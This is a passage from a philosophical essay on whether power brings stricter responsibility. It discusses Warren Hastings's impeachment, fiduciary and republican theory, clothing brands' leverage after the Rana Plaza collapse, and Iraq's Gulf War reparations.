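- *Benares.* Hastings demanded extra war payments from the ruler, Chait Singh, on top of the agreed tribute, then decided to fine him £500,000 for delay. He arrested Chait Singh in 1781, which set off a revolt, and deposed him.
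- *The Begums of Oudh.* Hastings pressed the nawab of Oudh, who owed the Company money, to seize the treasure of his own mother and grandmother. Burke accused Hastings of imprisoning the women and torturing their servants.
- *Presents and contracts.* The prosecution said that he had taken bribes and bought support with the Company's money.

Hastings's first defence was necessity. The Company was at war with the Marathas and with Hyder Ali of Mysore, whose army threatened Madras, and it had to find money quickly. This is a serious argument, because losing the war would have harmed many people who lived under the Company, as well as its shareholders. But it is a weak defence of what Hastings did in Benares. Burke had pointed out in his 1783 speech that the soldiers who took Chait Singh's fortress shared about £200,000 among themselves and refused even to lend it to the Company. Necessity can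 justify an act only if the act has a reasonable chance of meeting the need, and Hastings had provoked a revolt that brought the Company very little money.

Hastings also appealed to local custom. He argued that Asian rulers had always held arbitrary power and that he had inherited it, so nobody could judge him by European standards. Burke called this "geographical morality", as if "all the virtues die" when a ship crosses the equator. Burke's argument that Hastings was wrong about Asia is at least as strong as his better-known defence of universal standards. Mughal emperors had divided authority in each province among a viceroy with military power, a steward in charge of revenue, and judges, so there was no absolute power for Hastings to inherit. Islamic and Hindu law both condemned what he had done. Later in the trial, Burke summed up Hastings's duty as following the laws, rights and customs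 of the country he governed.

Anyone who wants to hold the powerful to a stricter standard must decide whose standard to use, which is often unclear. Burke argued that a ruler may not choose the laxest one available. In his view, Hastings could defend himself by showing that he had followed either English or Indian law, but not by claiming that neither applied to him.

Hastings's third defence was his results. The Company had kept its territories, its directors had thanked him, and Indian princes had sent testimonials. Lord Cornwallis, who followed him as governor-general, testified in 1794 that Hastings was popular in India. Burke replied that testimonials from people in a governor's power are evidence of fear, and said that the princesses of Oudh had thanked Hastings for leaving.

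### The verdict

The Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge in April 1795, seven years after the trial began. About a third of those who had attended the opening were dead, and only twenty-nine peers had heard enough of the case to vote. Most votes were unanimous, but on three questions five or six peers found him guilty.

Hastings's acquittal does not refute Burke's principle, because the peers voted on whether he had committed particular crimes, and parts of the evidence were weak. The prosecution had hoped that the Company's former accountant in Bengal would reveal corruption, but he denied that Hastings had made any illicit money.

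The two sides also disagreed about which rules should govern the trial. According to *The Low Principles of Jurisprudence* (2020), Burke insisted that an impeachment must override the "low" and "mean" standards of the common law, while Hastings demanded that the Lords follow the common law strictly. Hastings was surely right. A governor may have stricter duties than other people and still be entitled to the same rules of evidence when he faces ruin. Acton's presumption against holders of power may suit a historian, whose judgments don't send anyone to prison, but a criminal court that adopted it would convict innocent officials.

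The trial held Hastings to account in Bovens's sense, and he suffered consequences, though nobody had decided that he deserved them. His defence cost about £71,000 and ruined him. The Company later rescued him with a loan of £50,000 and a pension of £4,000 a year. If the trial itself is the punishment, it falls equally on the guilty and the innocent, and it may hardly affect a guilty official with rich friends.

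The trial also came too late to help anyone, since the Lords gave their verdict in 1795, fourteen years after Hastings deposed Chait Singh. A conviction would have punished Hastings and might have deterred his successors, but it would not have restored Benares to its ruler or paid back the begums. Judging people only after they have used their power works best when the harm can be reversed and somebody can afford to repair it, as when a trustee has to replace stolen money. It works much worse for wars and famines, where there is a stronger case for supervision like that of the Board of Control under Pitt's Act.

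Nobody at the trial represented the Indians whom the Company governed. The House of Commons chose the charges, and the House of Lords, which had no Indian members, decided them. Complaining from India had also been dangerous. Nandakumar, a Bengali official, accused Hastings of corruption in 1775, and the new British court in Calcutta had him hanged for forgery the same year. Burke called the hanging the murder "of all living testimony" and said that complaints from Indians then stopped. Whether or not the judges meant to protect Hastings, other witnesses had good reason to keep quiet. The danger of speaking against him weakens the case for the acquittal as well as the case for a conviction, because the peers could not know whether the princes' praise was sincere.

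Still, the trial drew public scrutiny that a quiet inquiry might not have. *Justice, War, and the Imperium* (2010) describes it as the first major public event in England, and arguably in Europe, to subject European colonial ambitions to close critique. Burke lost the case, but he forced the defenders of British rule in India to justify it.

### Trustees and states

Lawyers call a person in a trustee's position, such as a guardian, solicitor or company director, a *fiduciary*. The legal scholar Paul Miller argues that people are fiduciaries because they hold discretionary power over another person's important practical interests. A solicitor who sells a client's house, for example, uses authority that comes from the client. Miller infers that the power in a sense still belongs to the client, so the solicitor must use it only for the client's purposes. A fiduciary's main duty is loyalty, which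 forbids making secret profits from the position or entering situations where the fiduciary's interests conflict with the beneficiary's.

Miller's account covers fewer relationships than Goodin's. The café owner's rival, for example, exercises no authority on the owner's behalf and so owes the owner no loyalty.

The strong swimmer faced the same standard as everybody else, but the duty of loyalty is evidence that power can bring a stricter one. A merchant in Calcutta may buy low, sell high and keep the profit, but once he collects taxes, he may not profit from taxpayers in the same way. One could restate this as a single rule that nobody may profit from power they hold for others. The rule would still forbid the tax collector something it allows the merchant, which is what most people mean by a stricter standard.

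It is less clear that the duty of loyalty gets stricter as power grows. The trustee of a small family fund and the trustee of a huge pension scheme are equally forbidden to steal from it. Fiduciary theory supports a threshold above which a person with the right kind of power owes loyalty. The argument for supervising the pension trustee more closely also needs the premise that more people will lose more money if that trustee is disloyal. This premise supports stronger accountability without requiring a stricter duty.

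Evan Fox-Decent, a legal philosopher, extends the idea to states. A state taxes, judges and makes laws for people who mostly never agreed to its power. On his view, law can permit such one-sided power only if its holder must exercise it on behalf of the people subject to it, as their equal. He and Evan Criddle have argued that human rights follow from this relationship, and that states are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens. The theory does not depend on consent, so it applies to a company that won its power in battle.

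Treating power as a trust is useful for deciding what a conqueror owes, but dangerous when the question is whether the conqueror should be there at all. Calling rulers trustees can make conquest sound respectable, and empires used the idea for that purpose. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations described the welfare of peoples in former German and Ottoman territories as "a sacred trust of civilisation", and handed the peoples over to Britain, France and other powers.

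Loyalty is a different difficulty, because a solicitor serves one client while a ruler serves people who want different things. Burke was outraged that in 1772 Hastings's government auctioned the right to Bengal's great estates, so that old landowning families had to bid against moneylenders and speculators. The tenants who paid the rents may not have shared his view of the old families. Loyalty to the landowners might have required a governor to act against the tenants' interests.

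Fiduciary theorists can reply that ordinary trusts raise the same problem. If a widow receives the income from a fund and her children will inherit the capital, the trustee has to be fair to both. But the document that sets up a private trust usually specifies who should get what. Hastings had no such document for dividing the burden of taxation in Bengal, and a general duty to be fair to everyone does not settle how to divide it. For rulers, the duty of loyalty therefore becomes a duty to be even-handed, and people will disagree about what that requires.

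The ban on self-dealing does not face this difficulty, because nobody needs a theory of fair taxation to see that a governor must not take bribes. The charge that Hastings accepted presents was therefore, in principle, the simplest one against him. The Benares charge was harder to judge, because he was taking money from one ruler partly to defend other people.

The whole arrangement under which the Company governed violated the same ban. Its directors were supposed to earn dividends for shareholders, and now they also held power over people whose taxes could fund those dividends. A private trustee with such a conflict would normally have to resign. Burke admitted that even honest shareholders would not have made the governed their main concern. He might have concluded that no trading company should govern, but he based his case on what this one had done.

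### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who writes in the republican tradition of political thought, would draw the stronger conclusion that even a Company with excellent governors would have wronged the people of Bengal. He defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to power that somebody can use at will. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order but could begin tomorrow, as the slave knows. The people of Bengal would have stopped being dominated only if they had shared control over the government, for instance by electing it and being able to challenge its decisions.

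Critics object that this counts mere possibilities as harms. They say a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is almost entirely free. But people who depend on somebody's goodwill usually have to work to keep it, as the testimonials for Hastings illustrate. Burke thought the princes were flattering Hastings, even after he had left, because his colleagues still ruled. If Burke was wrong, nobody could have known the praise was sincere, because frightened subjects would have signed the same letters.

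Pettit's view is also hard to apply to people who cannot exercise control. It would be strange to say that loving parents wrong their newborn every day because it cannot control them. Courts and social workers can act for the baby, but they then have power over the family, and somebody has to control the courts and social workers. Adults in a minority face a similar problem when the majority controls the government. Pettit therefore wants individuals to have ways to contest decisions, in addition to elections, though no set of institutions gives each person much control.

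Benevolent power does not seem to always wrong the people under it. A doctor who takes charge after an earthquake without authorisation may wrong no one. But if the doctor is still in charge ten years later and has never asked the patients, they have a complaint even if they are all healthy. How long the power lasts and whether anyone could have arranged a way to control it both seem to matter. The Company had taxed Bengal for thirty years by the time of the verdict.

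Burke's comparison with a trust partly supports Pettit's view. The beneficiary of a private trust can normally take the trustee to court. When no individual can do so, as with a charity, English law lets the attorney general act instead. Burke could say that the Commons were playing this part for the people of India, but Parliament had licensed the Company, lent it money and shared in its profits, so it had an interest in the success of the trustee it was meant to hold to account.

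Burke accepted that if Britain could not govern India well without governing itself badly, "a ground is laid for their eternal separation", but he was sure that it could govern both well. Pettit's view gives another ground for separation, which is that Indians had no control over their government. Good government from London would not have changed that.

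## Clothing brands and their suppliers' factories: influence or contribution?

Most foreign clothing brands that buy from factories in Bangladesh own no factories there and employ none of the people who sew their clothes. Nor do they tax people or keep an army, as the East India Company did in Bengal, which included what is now Bangladesh. They still have a good deal of power, because garments made up 80% of the country's exports in 2013, according to Time's *Bangladesh Garment Factory Collapse* (2013), and a brand can take its orders elsewhere. This kind of power is *leverage*, the ability to influence what another actor does through a relationship with it. When something goes wrong in a factory, a brand with leverage can usually say truthfully that somebody else did the harm. That may settle the matter in the brand's favour on the contribution principle, but on the capacity principle the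 brand still has to explain why it did nothing.

### The collapse of Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building on the outskirts of Dhaka that contained five garment factories, a bank and some shops. The next morning, the bank and shop workers stayed outside. The garment workers also refused to go in, until their managers told them to work or go home and never come back. The building collapsed at about nine o'clock. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, gives this account in *Deadliest garment factory collapse ever kills 1,138 and injures thousands more*, and counts 1,138 dead and nearly 2,600 injured. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, reports at least 1,134 deaths in *Bangladesh, Rana Plaza and beyond*.

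The factories made clothes for Benetton, Mango, Primark, Walmart and others, and Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza* reports that at least 29 global brands were involved. One was Joe Fresh, which belongs to the Canadian grocery company Loblaw. Workers at New Wave, a factory in the building, had orders to go in that morning and finish 24,000 pairs of Joe Fresh jeans, according to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*.

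Many supply chains are longer than this. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes how the American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines. It ordered from an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, which divided the work among many small factories, and some of those factories gave sewing to people working at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so its managers could hardly have known who was sewing a particular shirt.

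Several people could have prevented the deaths at Rana Plaza. The managers could have sent everyone home and lost a day's production. The owner, Sohel Rana, or government inspectors could have closed the building. The workers, who had the least power of anyone involved, did try to use it.

The brands were far away and probably knew nothing about the cracks that morning, but they could have asked beforehand whether the buildings were sound. They had reason to ask, since a fire at another Bangladeshi factory, Tazreen Fashions, had killed at least 112 workers five months earlier.

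### What the brands then agreed to do

Within weeks, clothing companies and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement that the unions could enforce. More than 40 companies signed at first, and 67 had signed by early July, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). The total later passed 200.

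An independent inspector would examine the factories and publish the results. If a factory needed repairs, the brands that bought from it had to make it carry them out, and to stop buying from it if warnings failed. Threats alone might have bankrupted poor factories, so the brands also had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, or help in other ways, such as lending money or paying for the work. For two years they had to keep ordering at least as much as before from their main suppliers, as long as this was commercially viable and the factories complied. They also had to make suppliers respect a worker's right to stay out of a building that seemed unsafe without losing pay, a right that would have mattered more at Rana Plaza than any inspection report.

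The brands' duties under the Accord followed their leverage fairly closely. Each brand had to arrange inspections, repairs and training at factories that together made at least 30% of its Bangladeshi clothes, and inspections and repairs at its other major or long-term suppliers. A limited first inspection was enough at factories where the brand placed only occasional orders or bought less than a tenth of the output. But if that inspection found a high risk, the brand had to treat the factory as a major supplier, so a serious danger could increase a brand's duties even where it had little leverage. The companies paid for the inspection programme in proportion to how much they produced in the country, up to $500,000 a year each, a cap that presumably favoured the very largest buyers.

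A committee of three union members, three company members and a neutral chair from the ILO oversaw all this. Either side could take its decisions to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, and it gave workers' representatives a share in judging the brands, which the people of Bengal did not have at the trial of Warren Hastings.

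The brands chose to sign, however. The Accord shows what companies can do with their leverage, but a company that refused to sign could say it had never had a duty to use that leverage. The United Nations had been arguing for a decade about whether companies have such a duty.

### The sphere of influence

In 2000 the UN started the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose member companies promise to follow ten principles of good conduct "within their sphere of influence". Its designers drew the sphere as a set of circles, with a company's own workers in the middle, then its suppliers, the marketplace, the community and finally governments. They assumed that a company's influence, and so presumably its responsibility, weakened with each circle outward.

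The idea was harmless enough as a way to get managers thinking, but in 2003 a group of UN experts produced draft Norms that would have turned it into a legal boundary. *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (Wood, 2012), the fullest defence of a duty to use leverage, explains that a company would have had to promote and protect human rights within its sphere of influence, as well as respect them, and that these duties were much like a state's. The Norms' main author, David Weissbrodt, and a colleague reasoned that larger companies have more influence and therefore more responsibility for protecting human rights.

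Wood, a Canadian legal scholar who sympathises with the general idea, thinks this is too simple. It would mean that a huge company in a harmless business had greater duties than a small one in a dangerous business. A rich Canadian company with no suppliers, customers or shareholders in Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. Singer would not find that conclusion absurd, but it would be a demanding duty to put into a treaty.

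In 2005 the UN asked its Secretary-General to appoint someone to clarify companies' responsibilities. He chose John Ruggie, a political scientist and the main drafter of the Global Compact. Ruggie decided that a company's sphere of influence was the wrong way to define its responsibilities.

### Ruggie's objections

*Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”* (Ruggie, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of "influence": *impact*, the harm that a company's own activities or relationships cause, and leverage over somebody else who is causing harm or could prevent it. A clothing brand has an impact on a village downstream if its own dye works poisons the river, and it may have leverage if the dye works belongs to a supplier. The idea of a "sphere of influence" mixed up the people a company might harm with the people it might persuade. Closeness was also a poor measure of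 influence, since an internet company that violates its users' privacy can endanger people on the other side of the world.

This is a good objection to the diagram, but one could answer it by saying explicitly that both impact and leverage create duties. Ruggie had two arguments against this. The first was that basing responsibility on leverage assumes that "can implies ought". Companies would then be responsible for the conduct of everyone they could influence, even when they had contributed nothing to the harm.

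Ruggie was right that ability alone is not enough to create a duty, for the reasons that Mumford and Anjum gave. But his argument rules out every duty to use leverage only if we already accept the contribution principle. The man at the pond has a duty to rescue the child even though he did not contribute to the danger.

Ruggie's other argument was that leverage depends on what other people do, so they can manipulate it. A government that does not want to pay for factory inspectors could deliberately leave factories uninspected until public pressure forced foreign companies to inspect them. In a later report, which Wood quotes, Ruggie warned that a profitable company in a small, poor country might take on more and more of the work of government. It would have no democratic authority to do this, and the state would have less reason to learn to do the work itself. The East India Company, which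 came to govern much of India, is a precedent.

Still, the government might have neglected its inspections anyway. Some poor governments compete for foreign orders by exempting export factories from ordinary regulation, as Young points out, so the buyers' power may be one reason the inspectors are missing. If brands and government each wait for the other, the workers bear the risk in the meantime. The incentive problem does not seem a good enough reason to leave people in a building that may fall down, though it is a reason to keep pressing the government and to involve its officials in any private scheme, as the Accord's signatories promised to do.

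Ruggie also thought a standard based on control or causation was too narrow, because it would have let a brand disregard any supplier's factory it did not legally own. He proposed instead that companies practise *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable steps to discover, prevent and deal with harm. A company should look at the problems of the country where it operates, the effects of its own activities, and whether its business partners might involve it in abuses.

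### How leverage came back

The dispute then moved to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies that was writing a voluntary guide to social responsibility, ISO 26000. The 2009 draft told organisations that, in general, the more leverage they had, the greater their responsibility to use it. Ruggie wrote to the drafters that November, objecting that this would confuse companies. According to Wood, the drafters removed many of the offending passages, and the published version warns that being able to exercise influence does not always bring a responsibility to do so. But they missed at least one passage, on labour practices, which still links a high level of influence with a high level of responsibility to exercise it.

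Ruggie's own final text also made room for leverage. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011, and they distinguish three situations:

- A company that *causes* a harm should stop or prevent it.
- A company that *contributes* to a harm should stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
- A company that has done neither may still have a direct link to a harm, because a business partner is causing it in connection with the company's operations, products or services. It should then try to prevent or reduce the harm.

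A brand in the last situation should use any leverage it has over the factory. If it has none, it should try to gain some, perhaps by training the factory's managers or joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, taking into account what would happen to the workers. A brand that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show that it is still trying to end it.

The third situation is incompatible with a strict contribution principle, because the company owes something for a harm to which it contributed nothing. Wood goes further and concludes that the duty must come from the company's leverage, since nothing else could create it. But the business relationship could, and it seems to, because even a brand with no leverage has a duty to seek some. Leverage then determines what the brand can do to fulfil its duty. Ruggie could therefore accept the third situation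 and still deny that leverage creates responsibility.

A defender of the contribution principle might argue that it covers this case too, because anyone who buys from a dangerous factory helps to keep it running and so contributes to the danger. This argument has some merit, but it applies equally to everyone who buys the jeans. A principle meant to limit responsibility would then extend it to most people who buy clothes.

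### Wood's four conditions

Wood thinks the Guiding Principles do not go far enough. Many harms have so many causes that nobody can tell who contributed what, and the contribution principle then implies that nobody is responsible. Wood separates two questions that often get confused: whether a responsibility comes from a company's impact or from its leverage, and whether it is a responsibility to avoid harm or to do good. Together they give four types of responsibility, which might look like this for a clothing brand:

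| | Avoiding or reducing harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|
| **From impact** | Stop demanding prices so low that a supplier makes its staff work unpaid overtime | Pay for a clinic near the factory |
| **From leverage** | Press a supplier to repair a building that the brand did nothing to damage | Persuade a supplier to open a nursery for its workers' children |

Ruggie's framework covers the overtime case and some versions of the repair case, but treats the clinic and the nursery as optional. Wood believes companies can have duties of all four types, but does not attempt a systematic defence of duties to do good. The argument is much stronger for the repair than for the nursery.

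A company has a duty to use its leverage, in Wood's view, when four conditions hold:

- It has a *morally significant connection* to the victim or the wrongdoer, or the interest at stake is closely related to its business.
- It is *able to make an appreciable difference*, alone or with others.
- It can do so at an *acceptable cost*.
- The *threat* to somebody's human rights is substantial.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Wood derives them by adapting the duty to rescue, which applies even to complete strangers and therefore only in emergencies, when help is likely to work and places little burden on the rescuer. A company that already has a connection to the people in danger can fairly be expected to take on a greater burden, with less certainty of success, to prevent harms less serious than death. It owes a reasonable effort rather than success, because it does not control the result.

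Requiring a connection does most to answer Ruggie, because it releases the Canadian company from having to help in Cambodia and keeps companies from turning into substitute governments. It also has an uncomfortable implication, which Wood accepts. In a famous example of Lord Macaulay's, a surgeon need not take a train from Calcutta to Meerut to save somebody who is not a patient, even if that person will otherwise die. Singer would ask whether the surgeon had anything as important to do that day. The requirement is easier to defend for companies, since a brand that buys nothing from Bangladesh probably knows little about the factories there and has nobody to persuade.

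### Loblaw and New Wave

Loblaw's connection to New Wave was about as close as such connections get without ownership. New Wave's workers were in mortal danger inside the factory while making Loblaw's product. The cost of an inspection programme also seems acceptable for a large grocery company, if the Accord's limit of $500,000 a year is any guide, though repairs would have added to the cost.

Loblaw's ability to make a difference is more doubtful. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports that an Ontario court later found that Loblaw had little control over the factories. Anyone in Canada was also unlikely to hear about the cracks in time to telephone the managers. But even with little control, Loblaw had had leverage since it began placing orders. It could have made a structural inspection a condition of buying. If New Wave had preferred to lose one customer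 rather than agree, Loblaw could have approached the other brands that used the building.

In Wood's example of this kind of shared ability, the customers in a bar watch a rape. Even if no single customer could have stopped it, each should have tried to get the others to act. The Accord is fairly good evidence that brands could act together, although the publicity after the collapse must have made it much easier.

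So Loblaw probably had a duty to find out whether the building was safe and to press for repairs if it was not. It had no duty to guarantee the workers' safety, which was beyond its power. How much it was to blame depends on what it knew and what it tried to do. A brand that had placed one small order would have had a weaker version of this duty, and might have met it by supporting bigger buyers' efforts.

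How much Loblaw owed still depends on whether it contributed to the deaths, for example by insisting on a price or delivery date that New Wave could meet only by taking risks. Wood holds, rightly it seems, that a duty to use leverage can never require a company to ruin itself, whereas a company that is causing or contributing to abuses must stop even if it has to go out of business. The order for jeans does not by itself show that Loblaw contributed, because factories always have orders to finish.

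Survivors and relatives of the dead brought a $2 billion claim against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas, the firm it had hired to audit the factory. The Ontario Superior Court dismissed the claim in 2017, and the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. The law of Bangladesh governed the case, according to *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*. Under that law, most of the claims had come too late, and the rest were bound to fail.

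The courts reasoned partly that neither Loblaw nor its auditor had ever undertaken to check the building's structure. This resembles the case of Stone and Dobinson, whom the court held responsible for Fanny partly because they had started to look after her. In both cases, the reasoning may have the awkward effect of discouraging involvement. A brand that audits its suppliers thoroughly takes on a duty that a brand with a narrower contract avoids, so a cautious lawyer might advise brands to inspect less.

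The families therefore had to depend largely on generosity. The ILO chaired a committee that set up a fund for them, but contributions from brands were voluntary. While collection was still under way, Clean Clothes Campaign reported that the fund had received just over $17 million of the estimated $40 million it needed.

### Young's shared responsibility

Wood asks what one company owes. Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, thought this question could miss what was wrong with the clothing trade. A factory owner who pays badly may be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from an exporter. The exporter may in turn be under pressure from a brand that is competing for shoppers who like low prices. The workers often receive less than 6% of what a garment sells for. All these people may be following normal commercial rules, yet a great many workers still live under the threat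 of domination and poverty. Young calls this *structural injustice*.

Under the usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the *liability model*, a particular actor is responsible for a particular harm that their voluntary conduct caused. Young wants to keep this model for people like the managers at Rana Plaza. But finding some people guilty under it tends to make everyone else seem innocent, and it takes for granted the conditions under which they all acted. Young therefore adds a *social connection model*, under which everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to help change those processes, whether or not anyone can trace the effects of what they did. This responsibility is mainly about the future and does not imply blame.

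Young's model begins as a very loose contribution principle, since people acquire the responsibility by taking part. Power comes in when they have to decide how much each should do. Young proposes four considerations:

- *Power.* Those with more influence over the process should do more. A big brand can change a factory's behaviour much more easily than a shopper can.
- *Privilege.* Those who benefit from the injustice should do more, even if they have little power. This applies to people who enjoy cheap clothes and could afford dearer ones.
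- *Interest.* Those who would gain most from a change have a special part in bringing it about, and these are often the victims.
- *Collective ability.* Those who already belong to an organisation that can act, such as a union or a university, should use it.

The third of these, interest, can sound harsh. The workers at Rana Plaza had a stronger interest than anyone in keeping out of the building, but that did not help them when they were threatened with dismissal. Young presumably thinks that reformers who do not listen to the workers are likely to get things wrong. That is true, but it is an argument for giving workers a say more than for giving them a duty. Power and collective ability are better guides to who should act first. They also explain why the unions and the brands belonged together on the Accord's committee.

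The model is also vague about what anyone must do. A shopper who fully accepts it could join a campaign, write to a brand, pay more for shirts or give that extra money to a political party instead. Wood thinks connections this wide may suit a theory of collective responsibility but cannot determine what any one actor owes.

### Should anyone be to blame?

Young had practical reasons for avoiding blame. People who are told they are guilty defend themselves and accuse others, and nothing changes. Blame lets accusers "wallow in the past", a phrase of Young's that *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* quotes. Punishing one factory may also do little for its workers, since other factories with the same conditions are likely to open elsewhere.

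The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in the foreword to Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice*. Suppose that in 2012 a brand has a responsibility to press for safer buildings but does nothing, and in 2013 a building collapses. If responsibility for structural injustice only concerns the future, then in 2013 we can only tell the brand that it still has that responsibility. If it does nothing again, we can only tell it the same thing in 2014. The brand can go on like this for ever without being to blame, so it is hard to see in what sense it had a responsibility at all.

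Nussbaum seems to be right, because a duty that one can neglect indefinitely without deserving criticism is more like a suggestion. Young's practical worries can still hold, since it is often unwise to tell people they are to blame, even when they are. Campaigners who want a company to sign an agreement, for example, may do better to talk about next year's inspections than about blame.

Blame requires a reasonably definite failure, though, which is why differences in power matter. It would be unfair to blame a shopper in 2013 for not reforming the clothing trade, because no single act of theirs would have made much difference. But a large brand that kept buying after the Tazreen fire without asking about its suppliers' buildings failed to do something specific and easy. The Accord made such failures easier to identify by turning a vague shared responsibility into a list of tasks. One could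 then check whether a company had made a particular factory carry out its repairs, and take the company to arbitration if it had not.

### Every company, or only the largest?

The Guiding Principles apply the same responsibility to companies of every size. The text in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 14* adds that the scale and complexity of the measures a company takes to meet it may vary. A small importer may need only a few telephone calls where a multinational needs a department. But a small company whose business could do severe harm has to take measures that match the severity of that harm. This is the same standard that applied to the swimmers at the lake.

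However, the Principles are not law, and the introduction in Shift's *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* states that they create no new obligations under international law. Legislators who want to make due diligence compulsory have to decide which companies to supervise, and the European Union has chosen very few.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains. It was originally meant to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, as Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains. In February 2026 the EU raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Foreign companies are covered if they have a turnover of €1.5 billion within the EU, according to Exten-Wright's *EU Council approves Omnibus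 I Directive* (2026), and separate rules apply to some franchising and licensing businesses. Companies will not have to comply until July 2029.

Thresholds like these save smaller companies a lot of paperwork, and other laws use them too. But a company's total size is a poor measure of its leverage over a particular factory. The directive would cover a supermarket chain with 50,000 employees that buys one in a hundred of a factory's shirts, but not a brand with 4,000 employees that buys nearly all the rest. The Accord used a better measure, the share of a factory's output that each brand bought, though a government might find that harder to check than the number of employees. Large companies will presumably pass some of the requirements down to smaller ones through their contracts, so the gap in coverage may be narrower in practice.

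The amendments also weakened the consequences for a company that fails to meet its duties. National authorities can fine it no more than 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €45 million for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion. The EU dropped its common rules on when victims can claim compensation and left the matter to national law. EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies* (2026) reports that it also dropped a requirement that a member state's liability rules apply even where the law of another country would normally govern the case. That requirement dealt with one of the obstacles that defeated the Rana Plaza families in Ontario, where the judges decided that the law of Bangladesh applied.

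## Iraq's reparations and the 2003 invasion: do citizens answer for what their state does?

Unlike the Rana Plaza families, who had to rely on voluntary contributions, the victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait had a compulsory scheme, which paid out $52.4 billion. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, ordered the invasion without asking the Iraqi public. But the public bore the cost, because the money came out of Iraqi oil revenue that also had to pay for things like food and hospitals.

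### The bill for Kuwait

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss or damage that the invasion had caused to foreign governments, companies and individuals, and created the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) to decide the claims. Claimants asked for $352 billion, and the commission awarded about 15% of that to about 1.5 million of them, as Gaffey reported in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022). The commission gave priority to individuals, and the standard award for a person who had fled Kuwait or Iraq was $2,500. But nearly four-fifths of the money went to companies, governments and international organisations. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, whose wells retreating Iraqi troops had set on fire, according to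 The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*.

The Security Council at first took 30% of Iraq's oil export revenue for the fund. In 2000 it reduced the share to 25% to leave more for Iraqis' humanitarian needs. In 2003, after another American-led invasion had removed Saddam, it reduced the share to 5% and bound future Iraqi governments to this unless they and the commission agreed otherwise. Iraq paid nothing from late 2014 until 2018 because it was fighting the Islamic State group. It then resumed payments at 0.5%, and the share later rose to 3%. When Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, fifteen years after executing Saddam, most Iraqis were too young to remember the invasion of Kuwait.

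The $52.4 billion total comes to about $3,000 for each of the roughly 17.5 million people who lived in Iraq in 1990. Few of them can have had any influence over the decision to invade Kuwait. The usual defence of charging them is that a state remains the same legal person when its government changes. If a new government could refuse to pay the old one's debts, the victims would have to bear their own losses, and they had even less to do with the invasion than ordinary Iraqis did. Saddam and his circle could hardly have paid the whole sum, so some innocent people were going to lose money, and the question is whether there was a good reason for those people to be Iraqis.

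### The second invasion

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq, saying it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Kofi Annan, the UN's secretary-general, called the invasion illegal, which the American and British governments denied. People still disagree about whether the war was justified, but suppose it was not. Nobody set up a commission to compensate Iraqis for it, and Iraq went on paying reparations for invading Kuwait while American and British troops occupied Iraq.

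Unlike Saddam's government, the invading governments had won elections. The US Congress authorised the war in October 2002, a few weeks before congressional elections, so Americans could vote knowing what their representatives had done. In 2004 they re-elected President George W. Bush. If responsibility comes from control, Americans as a group had far more responsibility in 2003 than Iraqis had in 1990. But a single American had almost none, because one vote is very unlikely to decide a national election.

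We can compare a baker in Basra, in southern Iraq, in 1990 with three neighbours in Ohio. In 2002 and 2004, the voter supports politicians who backed the 2003 invasion. The protester votes against them and marches against the war. The non-voter stays at home.

A bill of $52.4 billion would have cost each American about $180. All three neighbours could have paid that more easily than the baker could pay $3,000. Their ability to pay is some reason to charge them, but the Swiss could have afforded it too. A theory of citizens' responsibility has to explain why Americans, and not the Swiss, should pay for an American war.

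### Responsibility without guilt

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought people could be responsible for their state's acts without being guilty of them. Arendt (1987) wrote in *Collective Responsibility* that guilt "always singles out; it is strictly personal". After the Second World War, some Germans declared that they were all guilty of what the Nazis had done to the Jews. Arendt thought this sounded noble but helped to excuse the people who really were guilty. In another essay, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (The Montreal Review), she called collective guilt "a highly effective whitewash".

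For Arendt, political responsibility comes from belonging to a community that has acted. Herzog explains in *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility* that, on this view, someone who voted for a government is no more responsible for its policy than a neighbour who voted for other candidates. So all three people in Ohio are equally responsible for the invasion in Arendt's sense. Only people without any political community escape this responsibility, and Arendt wrote that the complete innocence of stateless refugees showed how much they had lost.

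The baker is harder to classify. He belongs to Iraq, but Saddam has left him no public life in which his opinions count. Arendt thought losing such a public life was a large part of what made statelessness a calamity.

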